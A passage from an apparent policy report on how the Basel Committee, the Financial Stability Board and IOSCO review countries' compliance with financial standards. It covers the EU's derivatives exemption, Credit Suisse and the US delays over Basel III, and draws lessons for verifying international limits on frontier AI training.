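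The Federal Reserve's supervisors had identified some of the problems and had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed. In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had neither grasped how vulnerable the bank was nor pushed it hard enough to fix what they found. Peer reviewers would have missed these failures because they do not assess supervisors' work. The bank might not have been in their sample either, because the Basel standards are meant for internationally active banks and American regulators had exempted lenders like this one from the full liquidity standard.

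Banks can also window-dress, which means meeting a rule only on the day they report. The leverage ratio is easy to window-dress. It is a bank's core capital divided by its total exposures, without any weighting for risk, and the minimum is 3%. Suppose a bank has core capital of 3 and exposures of 105 for most of the quarter, which gives a ratio of 2.9%. In the last few days of the quarter, it does not renew some short-term loans, and its exposures fall to 98. It reports a ratio of 3.1% and makes the loans again a week later.

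In such a case the country's rules may match the standard perfectly, because the weakness is in the standard. The Committee responded in June 2019 by revising its standards to require banks to disclose the leverage ratio using daily averages for securities financing, the short-term lending against bonds and shares that is easiest to shrink for a few days. In October, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window-dressing in its framework for the largest banks, which must hold extra capital based on a score of their importance to the financial system. Reviewers can check that a country has adopted such amendments, but the national supervisor has to check a bank's daily figures to catch it still shrinking at the end of the quarter.

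The same gap would appear with a limit on AI training. Foreign officials could read a country's law and confirm that it caps training compute and lets an authority demand records from the companies. They would not learn from the law whether a company had trained a model above the cap, or whether the authority had ever demanded any records.

### The 2013 test of banks' own calculations

The Committee has sometimes looked beyond its members' written rules and found problems. Large banks may use their own models to decide how risky a loan is, if their supervisor approves. The model estimates how likely the borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose, and these two estimates largely determine the loan's risk weight. Two banks under identical rules can therefore report different risk-weighted assets for the same loan.

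To measure how much risk weights differed between banks, the Committee gathered supervisory data on more than 100 major banks and asked 32 large international banks for their estimates on the same set of borrowers (governments, banks and companies). The Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that average risk weights varied widely across the larger group, mostly for the legitimate reason that some banks hold riskier assets than others. But a material part of the variation came from differences in banks' and supervisors' practices.

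The common borrowers made this easier to see, because everyone was assessing the same risks. The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were safer than others. They disagreed about how safe, and for some outliers this was enough to move the capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. For a bank with capital of 10, the benchmark means risk-weighted assets of 100. If a more cautious bank puts the same loans at 125, then

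capital ratio = 10 ÷ 125 = 8%.

A more optimistic bank puts them at about 83 and reports 12%. So the same capital and loans could produce a ratio at the old 8% minimum or one well above it. Most of the banks were in a narrower range.

The test did not show which banks were wrong. Estimates differed most for governments, which rarely default, so banks have few past losses to learn from and can reach different answers in good faith. The Committee also could not tell from the spread alone whether a low estimate was a mistake or an attempt to hold less capital. The test did give national supervisors a list of banks to question, and supervisors and banks were using the results to improve consistency when the report came out.

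This test gives more reason than the rule reviews to think that a network can verify something. Although the Committee has no inspectors, it found differences that no reading of national rules would have revealed, because supervisors and banks gave it comparable data. AI institutes could run a similar test by giving several laboratories or governments the same description of a training run and comparing the compute totals they calculate. This would expose differences in how they count, but it would not detect a training run that nobody had reported.

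### The output floor

In December 2017 the Committee limited how much a bank can gain from its own models. Under the output floor, the bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standard factors that the Committee sets for everyone. It must then use whichever is larger: the total from its models, or 72.5% of the total from the standard factors. Take a bank with capital of 10 whose models give 100, while the standard factors give 160. The floor is 0.725 × 160 = 116, so

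capital ratio = 10 ÷ 116 = 8.6%,

compared with 10% before. The bank can still use its models, but a very optimistic one no longer brings it much benefit.

A floor is also easier for outsiders to check than a model. Reviewers only need to confirm that the national rules contain the right percentage and standard factors, without judging whether a bank's estimate of default risk is sensible. An AI limit may likewise hold up better if it is a crude rule that outsiders can check than if it is a refined one that depends on the company's own estimate.

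Even so, the floor complicates the grading, because deviations that have no effect individually can have one together. Suppose a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 120. National rules contain two errors, each of which lowers the total under the standard factors by 10, from 170 to 150 in all. The floor is 0.725 × 150 = 108.75, which has no effect because it is below 120. If the team corrects one error, the floor rises to 116, which is still too low to matter. If it corrects both, the floor rises to 123.25 and the bank's risk-weighted assets have to go up. Assessors who tested the errors one at a time would report that neither had any effect. The Committee therefore has them remove all deviations at once before deciding the overall grade.

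By the end of September 2026 the floor was in force in around 85% of member jurisdictions, many of which are phasing it in. Canada started early, but in February 2025 its bank supervisor, OSFI, postponed further increases indefinitely because it could not tell when other countries would implement the full standard (*Benchmarking Canadian Bank Capital Ratios to International Peers*, 2026). The same worry about competitiveness held regulators back in the 1980s. A peer review will eventually record the delay as a deviation if it is still in place, but it can't make other countries implement the standard, which is what Canada was waiting for.

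### The complaint that reviewers follow a checklist

Banks have a different objection. Hugh Carney, an executive at the American Bankers Association, argues in *ABA Viewpoint* (Carney 2025) that assessors mark countries down for harmless differences in wording and ignore how much capital they require. His example is securitisations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell to investors in slices. The Basel standard in force at the time relied partly on credit ratings to decide how risky a slice was. After the 2008 crisis, Congress barred American regulators from relying on such ratings, so they wrote a formula instead. The 2014 review of the United States counted the formula as a deviation, even though the regulators' own analysis found that it required more capital on average than the standard did.

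Carney would like reviewers to look at the total capital that a country's rules produce and to give credit for stricter requirements. American rules exceed the Basel minimum in several ways, including by requiring annual stress tests and additional capital for the largest banks. In May 2025, Carney expected American regulators to apply the standard factors in full, as if the output floor were 100% instead of 72.5%, but warned that reviewers could still grade the country non-compliant because of technical differences.

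The Committee's handbook contains a partial answer to the complaint. The line-by-line comparison is only the starting point. The second assessor is meant to remove differences of wording, the team leader must keep the team focused on substance, and the Review Team must judge whether they succeeded. These instructions suggest that the complaint had some basis, and Das and Byres mention similar complaints from members. The Committee does not concede the other point, and stricter rules still cannot make up for weaker ones.

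That refusal is easier to defend than Carney allows. A formula that requires more capital on average can require less for some banks or assets, and trouble tends to build up there. If countries could offset lax rules in one area with strict rules in another, assessors would also have to decide how to weigh one against the other, and every government would argue for its own weighting. Still, a low grade misleads investors if the country's total requirement is higher for every bank.

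The association's position is also less settled than it sounds, because in the same article Carney urges the United States to roll back many of the stricter rules and concedes that this would make reform of the reviews much less necessary. If the reviews gave credit for those rules, the US grade would have to fall once the rules were gone.

### A calendar that runs to 2030

Reviews are slow compared with the industry they cover. The Committee agreed on its final post-crisis standards between 2017 and 2020 and wanted most of them in force from January 2023. The Committee reported that by the end of September 2026, three quarters of its members had published all the rules and 47% had put them all into effect. It expects the rest to be nearly complete by mid-2027.

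The first reviews of leverage-ratio rules came out in October 2026. Those for China, the European Union and the United States are due in the second quarter of 2027. The first review of rules on risk-weighted assets, Hong Kong's, is due at the end of 2026. Reviews of the European Union and the United States are due in the second quarter of 2029, China at the end of that year, and Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye in the second quarter of 2030. By then the oldest of these standards will be more than twelve years old. The new reviews leave out the definition of capital, the numerator of the ratio, which assessors last examined between 2012 and 2016.

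Russia has dropped out of this work almost entirely. It does not appear in the timetable for either set of reviews, and the Committee omits it from progress reports because Russia has not updated the Committee on its rules since September 2021. Both the monitoring and the reviews depend on countries supplying information, and the Committee cannot send anyone to collect it.

New tests of banks' calculations will also have to wait, because the Committee considers them possible only after its members have fully implemented the changes to risk-weighted assets. For now, it can compare what the rules require but has no recent comparison of how banks apply them.

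## What happened when the European Union and the United States departed from Basel III

By the end of 2014 the Basel Committee had graded nine members' capital rules against Basel III. Seven members, including China and Japan, received the grade "compliant". The exceptions were the United States and the European Union, home to 22 of the 30 banks that the FSB then considered most important to the global financial system. They are the hardest test of peer review because other members have little leverage over either.

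### The two reviews of December 2014

The Committee published both reviews on 5 December. It divided the capital framework into 14 components, of which 13 applied to the United States, and graded each one before settling on an overall grade. The press releases, the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) and its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014), give these results:

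| Grade | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 components | 7 components |
| Largely compliant | 4 components | 4 components |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 (banks' own models of credit risk) | 2 (securitisation, standard method for market risk) |
| Non-compliant | 1 (counterparty risk on derivatives) | None |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The Committee found that the EU had missed key provisions of the standard and that the United States had missed only minor ones. Each member's overall grade is one notch above the grade for its worst component, which is the highest the current handbook normally allows.

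The EU's poor grade for credit-risk models came mainly from its treatment of loans to governments and smaller companies. *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains that EU law gave banks more room than Basel did to treat government debt as riskless, and let them hold less capital against loans to smaller companies.

One of the two bad American grades was for the securitisation formula that Carney defends. The formula sets a higher requirement on average, but the Basel Committee's full review, *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), found that it gave some large banks materially lower risk-weighted assets than the Basel standard would have. The other bad grade was for market risk, the risk of losses on bonds, shares and derivatives that a bank holds for trading. American regulators had made permanent a rule that Basel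 allowed only for a transition. They replied that they had been waiting for the Committee to finish a wider revision of the market-risk standard, and agreed to consider changes as quickly as possible once it did.

The review acknowledges that a third American grade would have been lower without a late proposal. On 18 November 2014, less than three weeks before publication, the agencies proposed to add some missing requirements for credit-risk models to their rules. The assessors moved the cut-off date to the end of November and counted the proposal, although the agencies did not expect to finish it until 2015.

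### The exemption for derivatives

The EU's worst grade was for an exemption that takes some explaining. Suppose an airline signs a long contract with a bank to fix its interest costs, and rates then move so that the airline will probably owe the bank 10. The bank counts the 10 as an asset, but subtracts an allowance for the chance that the airline will not pay. This allowance is the credit valuation adjustment (CVA). In simplified form, if the chance of default is 2% and the bank would lose 60% of what it is owed, then

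CVA = 10 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.12.

If the airline's finances worsen and the chance of default rises to 10%, the CVA becomes 0.60. The bank loses 0.48 even though the airline has not missed a payment. The Committee estimated that such revaluations caused about two thirds of banks' counterparty losses in the 2008 crisis, and actual defaults the rest. Basel III therefore required banks to hold capital against this risk.

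EU law adopted the charge but exempted trades with most non-financial companies, pension funds and public bodies, and trades within a banking group. According to Bruegel, lawmakers added the exemption late in the process to help banks finance governments and companies. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed banking rules, disagreed with it from early on. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA recommends removal of CVA exemptions in updated Basel III impact assessment* (2019) describes advice in which the EBA argued that banks face more CVA risk on these customers' trades than on comparable trades with collateral, because these customers often do not have to post any.

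Using data from 169 banks for the end of 2016, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2018) estimated that the median bank's credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge would be 3.06 times as high if the exempt trades counted. *EU banks' CVA capital to triple if exemptions axed*, a Risk.net article, reports that seven banks' capital ratios would have fallen by more than 2 percentage points. *CVA exemption in Basel III could save EU banks more than €18bn* reports a later EBA estimate that keeping the exemption for companies would save banks €18.2 billion. By comparison, EU banks would have needed an estimated €135.1 billion of additional capital to meet the whole final Basel III package.

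The United States had a smaller gap in the same area. In early 2014 seven of its 15 largest and most international banks were still in a trial period for the advanced rules, and their reported capital ratios included no separate CVA charge. The reviewers criticised how long the trial period was taking but graded the American rules on counterparty risk "largely compliant".

### What the EU did about the findings

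The EU's own bank regulators mostly sided with the Basel Committee. The EBA first tried to cancel out the exemption through guidelines for supervisors, which it called a short-term solution. *EBA lacks mandate for new CVA push, critics claim* reports that corporate treasurers were furious and that critics accused the agency of undoing "by the back door" what lawmakers had granted. Almost four years after the Basel grade, *Staying alive* called the exemption "the deviation that will not die." In December 2019 the EBA formally advised the European Commission to remove it.

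The Commission's proposal for the final Basel III package kept the exemption anyway. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, objected that the exemption left banks exposed to uncovered risks, according to KPMG's *Basel reforms*. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024), keeps the exemption with two additions. A bank that hedges the CVA risk on exempt trades may include those trades in its calculation, and every bank must now tell its supervisor what the charge on its exempt trades would have been.

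So the exemption survives, but supervisors can see what it is worth to each bank. Banks have to report this only to the authorities, so investors do not benefit directly. The EBA also monitors how national supervisors deal with trades with companies outside the EU, which are one part of the exemption. It published a follow-up review, *Competent authorities have made progress in their approaches*, in November 2025. EU banking law may soon change again. In July 2026 the Commission published a report on the competitiveness of European banks, which PwC Legal's *The European Commission's Report on Banking Competitiveness* (2026) describes as a roadmap for sweeping legislative changes.

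The EU moved further from the standard on loans to smaller companies in 2019, when it extended the capital discount to larger loans. Its record on government debt is mixed. In 2014 the Committee welcomed a plan to limit the special treatment of this debt over time, but in its 2024 regulation the EU brought back a temporary concession for bonds that one member state issues in another's currency, citing the pandemic and Russia's war against Ukraine.

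The regulation also created new departures. Its preamble promises to implement Basel III "faithfully", and then to avoid a significant increase in overall capital requirements. One of the concessions concerns the output floor. Take a loan of 100 to a company that has no credit rating but that the bank considers safe. The standard factor is 1.0, so the loan adds 72.5 to the floor. Under the EU's temporary factor of 0.65 it adds

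0.725 × 65 = 47.1.

In a 2022 opinion, the ECB said this concession and two others were "not justified from a prudential and financial stability perspective." The EU did give most of them an end date, and lawmakers can extend several by up to four years.

The Committee had few ways to follow up on its findings. The EU and the United States each submitted a report every March from 2016 to 2019 on what they had done in response. The national authorities wrote these reports themselves, and the Basel Committee (2017) published them with a note that it had not evaluated the actions described. The Committee's list of assessments includes no such reports from any member after March 2019, and it does not include the new assessment of American securitisation rules that the 2014 reviewers had recommended.

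### Whether the low grade cost the EU anything

Bruegel expected investors to trust European banks less, the EU to lose influence in the Basel Committee, and other countries to use its example to excuse their own departures. The credit rating agency Fitch likewise thought that better compliance would reduce investors' scepticism, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). Both views are plausible, but they are predictions made within days of the grade, and neither Bruegel nor Fitch measured an effect on banks' funding costs or on negotiations in Basel. Fitch also noted that, despite the grade, European banks had become better capitalised since the crisis.

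The political reaction was mostly defiant. Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament called the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency" and insisted that it could not change democratic decisions. The Commission was more conciliatory than it had been about a preliminary review in 2012. No Committee member restricted European banks' access to its market because of the grade. If the grade did any harm, it was apparently too little to outweigh the €18.2 billion that the exemption saved.

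### The final package in the United States

American regulators did not publish a proposal for the final Basel III package until July 2023, six months after members were supposed to apply it. By their own estimate, it would have raised the affected banks' capital requirements by 16% overall. It went beyond the Basel minimum in some respects, for example by ending the use of banks' own models for credit risk.

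Banks campaigned against the 2023 proposal, partly through public advertising. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 9%, but the agencies never formally proposed it. In March 2026 they withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reports that the new plan would lower requirements by about 5%.

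A bank that must now hold $100 of capital would have needed $116 under the first version, $109 under the second and $95 under the third. The comparison is rough because the estimates do not all cover the same banks. But in under three years, the plan changed from a substantial increase in required capital to a cut.

The cut does not by itself put the United States in breach of Basel III, because American requirements exceeded the minimum in several areas, which leaves some room to lower them. Whether they stay above the minimum for each type of asset depends on the details of the final rules. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told Congress at the start of December that the rules were nearly ready. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that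 the Federal Reserve's board scheduled votes for 10 December 2026 on the rules and on the additional capital that the largest banks must hold.

American regulators are almost four years late, and even later on the market-risk rule that reviewers criticised in 2014. The Committee published its revised market-risk standard in 2016 and amended it in 2019, so the reason American regulators gave for waiting has not applied for years.

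### Delays in Brussels and London

European lawmakers had prepared for an American delay. The 2024 regulation states that banks can easily move trading business across borders, and that different rules in different countries would make fair competition impossible. It therefore allows the Commission to adjust the market-risk rules temporarily if other members of the Basel Committee fall behind. According to KPMG, the ECB had wanted the Commission to have narrower powers and stressed that the rules should start by 2025.

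The Commission used the power almost at once. In July 2024 it postponed the market-risk rules from January 2025 to January 2026, and in June 2025 it postponed them again, to January 2027. According to Mondaq's *Regulatory monitoring*, the EBA confirmed in August 2025 that banks would keep calculating these requirements with the old models. The rest of the EU's package took effect on schedule in January 2025.

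In January 2025 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, delayed its whole Basel III package by a year, to January 2027, so that American plans could become clearer. That July it proposed delaying the market-risk rules on banks' own models by another year. Canada had the same concern about American plans when it stopped raising its output floor.

Other members went ahead, but the length of the delay varied by subject. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the revised credit-risk rules were in force in around 80% of member jurisdictions by September 2025, and the revised market-risk rules in nearly 40%. A year later the shares were around 85% and just over 40%, and only one more jurisdiction had put the market-risk rules into effect. The CVA standard was at nearly 70% in both years. These figures measure whether rules are in force, not how closely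 they follow the standard, so an exemption like the EU's does not lower them.

Competition is the most likely explanation for the gap. A bank cannot easily move a loan to a local company abroad, but it can book a trade in New York instead of Paris. A country that adopts market-risk rules alone therefore risks losing more business. The dominant-market explanation of the 1988 accord applies here in reverse. The United States used its market to get that standard adopted, and now other countries hesitate because the United States has not adopted these rules. Peer review cannot fix this, because each country that waits has a reasonable excuse. AI developers can also rent computing power abroad, so a limit on training could stall in the same way if one leading country held back.

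### Failure against large members, or a limit on their departures

There is a strong case that peer review fails against large members. The EU's exemption is still in place 12 years after the Committee issued its worst grade, despite repeated objections from the EU's own experts, and the EU has since added new concessions. American regulators agreed to reconsider their market-risk rule but had not replaced it by early December 2026. Neither the EU nor the United States faced a penalty, and reviewers will not assess these rules again until 2029.

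Defenders of the reviews can argue that these departures were narrow, since 12 of the EU's 14 components and 11 of the 13 American ones were at least largely compliant. The 2014 review prompted American regulators to propose missing requirements for credit-risk models within months. The reviews also recorded the article of law behind each departure and the banks affected. The EBA and the ECB could then compare European law with an agreed text, and under the new reporting duty supervisors will continue to see how much the exemption is worth. It is uncertain how much of this the reviews caused, because the EBA had its own legal duty to monitor the CVA charge and might have criticised the exemption even without a bad grade from Basel.

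Whether a departure could be corrected depended largely on who had made the rule. American regulators could themselves propose changes to the rules on credit-risk models, and they did so under pressure from their peers. But the European Parliament and the EU's governments had written the CVA exemption into law, and Congress had forbidden regulators to rely on credit ratings. The officials who meet in Basel could not change either law. The Committee did move closer to the United States on credit ratings. A few days after the reviews, it published a new securitisation standard that included, for countries that do not use ratings, a formula similar to the American one.

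Peer review therefore has limited power over the largest members. It can get their regulators to correct rules within their control, and it makes other departures public. But twelve years of evidence suggest that publicity is not enough to reverse a departure that a legislature made deliberately, as the EU did to make hedging cheaper for companies.

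## The Financial Stability Board's peer reviews and public naming

The FSB's reviewers judge how well a supervisor does its job, which the Basel Committee's reviewers do not. In January 2012 they told Switzerland that its bank supervisor needed more staff and stronger powers. After Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, a second team found many of the same weaknesses. The FSB has also tried to pressure countries by publishing a list of those that refuse to cooperate, though it has been very cautious about which countries it names.

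### What countries agree to when they join

FSB members agree to implement international standards and undergo peer reviews, which the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* calls "an obligation of membership". They also promise to take part in international assessments and to disclose how closely they follow the standards. They have committed to undergo the main assessment, the IMF and World Bank's Financial Sector Assessment Program, every five years.

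These duties require members to undergo review far more than to act on the findings. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, wrote in the foreword to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) that the organisation "fully respects the independence of jurisdictions in deciding when and how to implement" what they have agreed. He added that the FSB's work still depends on members following through, since each consented to the recommendations.

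### Country reviews and thematic reviews

A country review usually comes two to three years after an IMF and World Bank assessment. Officials from other members check what the country has done about its most important recommendations. They can also review a topical subject that the assessment did not cover. In late 2026, for instance, the FSB published a review of how Türkiye regulates crypto-assets.

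The FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2024) shows how a review works. An official from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority led a team of five others, from the central banks of Australia, Italy and Britain, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the EU agency that deals with failing banks. Three members of the FSB's secretariat supported them. The Swiss authorities answered questionnaires and held discussions with the team, which then drafted a report. An FSB committee debated the draft in November 2023, and the FSB published the final version in February 2024.

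In a thematic review, officials examine one policy across many countries. A recent one on crypto-assets covered 37 jurisdictions, some of them outside the FSB. According to CoinGeek, a trade publication, the reviewers found that implementation was inconsistent and that many countries had yet to act. An October 2026 review also found gaps in public backstop funding, which is temporary public money that keeps a failed bank running while the authorities restructure it.

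While a Basel team grades the text of a country's rules, the FSB's reviewers ask whether a policy works, so they can criticise a supervisor even if its rules match the standard perfectly. The Swiss review makes recommendations but gives no overall grade. Without a low grade to avoid, a country is probably under less pressure to change its rules before the review is published. The reviewers also depend heavily on what the national authorities tell them.

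### Credit Suisse and the Swiss supervisor

Switzerland volunteered for its second FSB review in 2022–23. The review examined how the country treated banks so large that their failure could damage the global financial system. Switzerland had two such banks, Credit Suisse and UBS. The FSB had already set the review's scope when Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 and UBS took it over.

Credit Suisse met every requirement that a reviewer of rules would check, and some were unusually strict. International standards require a bank of its kind to have loss-absorbing capacity (capital, plus debt that the authorities can convert into capital if the bank fails) of at least 18% of its risk-weighted assets. At the end of 2020, Switzerland required Credit Suisse to have 28.6%.

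The bank's liquidity also looked ample. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress, and the standard minimum is 100%. The Basel Committee had graded Switzerland's version of this rule "compliant". Credit Suisse's ratio averaged about 153% from January 2023 until the heaviest withdrawals in mid-March. But customers withdrew their money much faster than the formula assumed, and the bank ran short.

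The FSB's reviewers looked at the supervisor, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA). Of its full-time workforce of about 550, the equivalent of only 18.5 full-time staff, or roughly 3%, directly supervised the two giant banks. Including risk specialists and the staff who handled enforcement and failing banks, the number was 63, up from 53 in 2018. FINMA relied on outside auditors for much of its inspection work. The banks paid these auditors directly, and the reviewers thought this might make the auditors hesitate to report serious problems.

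Much of this was familiar. CDBF, a Swiss source of commentary on financial law, points out that four of the review's ten recommendations were not entirely new. The FSB had raised several of the issues in its first review in 2012, and the IMF had recommended a framework for early intervention in 2019:

| Issue | Earlier advice | Findings in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Hire more people and build up expertise (2012) | FINMA needs more resources, especially to supervise the merged bank |
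| Outside auditors | Carry out more inspections directly and oversee auditors better (2012) | FINMA still relies considerably on auditors whom the banks pay |
| Penalties | A power to impose fines would be desirable (2012) | FINMA has fewer sanctions than its peers and cannot publish its enforcement proceedings |
| Early intervention | Create a framework for it (2019) | FINMA needs powers to act on forward-looking signs of trouble |

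The reviewers also recommended a regime that would make it easier to act against individual senior managers. FINMA largely agreed. Two months earlier, its own report on the crisis had requested such a regime, the power to impose fines and more freedom to publicise its proceedings. FINMA could not grant itself these powers, so the changes depended on persuading Swiss lawmakers, who have no seat on the FSB.

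It is unclear whether stronger powers would have saved Credit Suisse. FINMA did use the powers it had. After the bank lost heavily on its dealings with the investment fund Archegos, FINMA ordered the bank to reduce its risks and hold more capital, and opened enforcement proceedings. It concluded them in July 2023, four months after the bank collapsed. This case supports the reviewers' criticism that such proceedings are cumbersome and poorly suited to a crisis.

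Some improvements were already under way when the review came out. FINMA planned to raise the number of direct supervisors from 18.5 to 22, stricter liquidity requirements for large banks applied from January 2024, and the final Basel III rules were due a year later. New legal powers have taken longer. In 2025 the IMF again urged Switzerland to let FINMA intervene early and impose fines, International Business Times reported. These powers are arguably needed more than before, because the merged bank's exposures are around 200% of Swiss national income, more than those of any other such bank relative to its home economy.

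The Swiss case is stronger evidence that peer review finds problems than that it gets them fixed. Foreign officials with no right to inspect a bank identified weaknesses in Swiss supervision more than a decade before those weaknesses mattered. But the FSB did not review Switzerland again until the crisis had almost begun, and it could not make Switzerland act in the meantime.

### Which countries the FSB was willing to name

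At their London summit in April 2009, G20 leaders asked the FSB for ways to deal with countries that did not follow financial standards or cooperate with other regulators. The FSB started an initiative in March 2010 that examined all 24 of its member jurisdictions and 37 others, which it chose mostly for their financial importance.

The test covered cooperation and information exchange among regulators of banks, insurers and securities markets. It also covered basic powers, such as inspecting firms, because a supervisor without them has little information to share. To pass, a country needed the IMF and World Bank to have assessed it as compliant or largely compliant with all, or all but one, of the relevant principles. For securities, joining IOSCO's information-sharing agreement counted as full compliance.

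The FSB could label a country "non-cooperative" for making too little progress on known weaknesses, for failing to cooperate satisfactorily with the process (for example, by withholding its latest assessment), or for not talking to the FSB at all. The IMF and the World Bank supplied the assessments, but their legal frameworks barred them from taking part in decisions about which countries to name.

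In November 2011 the FSB published the names of all 61 jurisdictions. Its statement, the FSB's *Global adherence to regulatory and supervisory standards on international cooperation* (2011), sorts them as follows:

| Result | Jurisdictions | Of which FSB members |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently strong adherence | 41 | 17 |
| Taking recommended action or making progress | 18 | 7 |
| Non-cooperative | 2 | 0 |

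The FSB listed two jurisdictions, Venezuela and Libya, as non-cooperative because they had not talked to it. It specified that the Libyan listing referred to the former regime, which had just fallen, and said it would approach the new authorities. Venezuela was therefore the only country on the list whose government was still in power.

The seven members in the middle row included China, India and Russia. Assessors had found weaknesses in Russia's supervision of banking, insurance and securities, all three of the areas tested. Russia avoided the bottom category because it was in dialogue with the FSB and had a new assessment under way or requested. China's first assessment was in progress.

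The most charitable explanation for the short list of named countries is that the threat of publicity had already worked. In April 2011, six months before it named any country, the FSB reported in *Promoting global adherence* that all but a few of the countries it had contacted either met the standards or were carrying out reforms. The same progress report describes identifying non-cooperative countries and helping them improve as parts of one effort. Since the aim was to get countries to cooperate, a short list could be a sign of success.

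Still, a country could stay off the list with little effort by answering the FSB's letters and asking for an assessment. By the end of 2014, 46 jurisdictions met the standards, only five more than in 2011, and 13 were working towards them, according to an FSB release republished by Mondo Visione. Venezuela was still refusing to talk. The 2011 statement announced no penalty for the countries it named, whereas being on the Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering lists can drive business away from a country.

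The FSB also decides by consensus, which makes condemning a member awkward. Any of the seven members in the middle row could have objected to a harsher label. The initiative offers no example of a network publicly naming a powerful member as non-cooperative, and powerful members would matter most for a limit on frontier AI.

### The G20's review of unfinished reforms

By 2025 the G20 had begun to worry that countries were losing interest in carrying out the reforms they had agreed after the 2008 crisis. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency, asked the FSB to review 15 years of its own work encouraging and monitoring the reforms. The FSB appointed Quarles as an external chair. He worked with the heads of the Saudi central bank, the German financial regulator and the Bank for International Settlements, and a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan.

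In the interim report of October 2025, Quarles described much progress but also "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years." Countries had nearly finished the reforms of derivatives markets. Elsewhere the gaps were larger:

- Basel III was still incomplete after a process that was "nearing two decades", and some FSB members feared that the delays and differences had themselves become a source of risk.
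- Many authorities still lacked some of the money or legal powers they would need to deal with the failure of a large bank without a bailout.
- Rules for money market funds and similar investment funds were uneven. Investors can often withdraw from these funds faster than the funds can sell what they own.

The interim report notes that all this happened even though an active monitoring programme had made people more aware of the reforms. It adds, "We should ask ourselves why," but leaves the answer for later. The admission is striking because monitoring is the network's main tool, although the report cannot show how much worse implementation would have been without monitoring.

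When it appointed Quarles, the FSB (2025) said that the final report, due in 2026, would assess its monitoring tools. The second report came out in October 2026 and concentrates on an earlier stage, policy design. It assesses how far the FSB's policy design helps members implement its policies, according to Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*. Better design could help where a standard is vague or impractical. It would do less about the EU's derivatives exemption or the long American delay over Basel III, because the main obstacles there were political.

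### The August 2026 letter on frontier AI

On 28 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. He included frontier AI among the risks to financial stability, mainly because it could make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more widespread. Many banks depend on the same few technology suppliers, so an attack on one supplier could shake confidence in the whole system.

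Vasques (2026) reports in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* that many jurisdictions lack sufficient protocols. Bailey warned that differences between countries' laws and defences "may themselves become a source of vulnerability", because an incident that starts in one country can do damage in others. Vasques cites Anthropic's Mythos as an example of the new models. The company unveiled it in April 2026 but kept it from general release because of its hacking abilities.

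Bailey asked governments to prioritise support for "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis". He wanted financial firms to prepare for more software flaws and faster patching, and to make sure they and their most important suppliers could recover from an attack.

The request to governments goes well beyond what the FSB can do. In its announcement of the letter, the FSB (2026) said it was looking for steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise". The financial authorities it coordinates can tell a bank how to manage the AI it uses, but they have no general power to decide whether a company may train or release a model. The FSB cannot inspect an AI laboratory, and its peer reviews cover financial policy.

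The Financial Stability Board could advise the users of AI, and in October 2026 it published 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt the technology. A bank could follow all of them and still face attacks from a model whose developer had released it without any safety test.

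## IOSCO's information-sharing agreement and the legal powers it demands

Reviewers from Basel and the FSB often ran into laws that only a legislature could change, such as those limiting the Swiss supervisor's powers. IOSCO, the network of securities regulators, has had more success getting legislatures to change such laws. Regulators want to join its information-sharing agreement, and IOSCO admits them only after checking that their national law gives them the necessary powers.

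Securities regulators obtain evidence for one another under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002). They need this because someone who trades on inside information in Sydney can use a broker in a second country and a company in a third, and the Australian regulator has no power over either. Before 2002, regulators relied mostly on agreements between two countries. Connecting every pair of 130 regulators this way would take 8,385 agreements, whereas each regulator has to sign the memorandum only once.

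### What an applicant must be able to do

The memorandum is not legally binding, and a regulator gains no new powers by signing it. It must already hold them under national law, which it proves by answering nine questions and attaching the relevant statutes. It has to show that it can:

- obtain records complete enough to reconstruct any trade in securities or derivatives, including the money that moved through bank and brokerage accounts
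- identify the account holder, the time, price and size of the trade, and the bank or broker that handled it
- find out who ultimately owns or controls a company (the beneficial owner)
- take statements from people who may know something relevant
- pass all of this to foreign regulators for use in civil, administrative or criminal cases
- keep foreign requests confidential.

Bank secrecy laws must not prevent a regulator from helping. The regulator must be able to help even when it has no interest of its own in the case, and it may not refuse on the grounds that the conduct would be legal in its own country. Applicants must also explain which records firms have to keep and for how long, since a power to demand records is of little use if firms haven't kept them.

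Some of these requirements are flexible. According to IOSCO's *MoU FAQS*, a regulator can qualify even if it can take only voluntary statements, or if it has to get bank records through another government body.

### Screening and the waiting list

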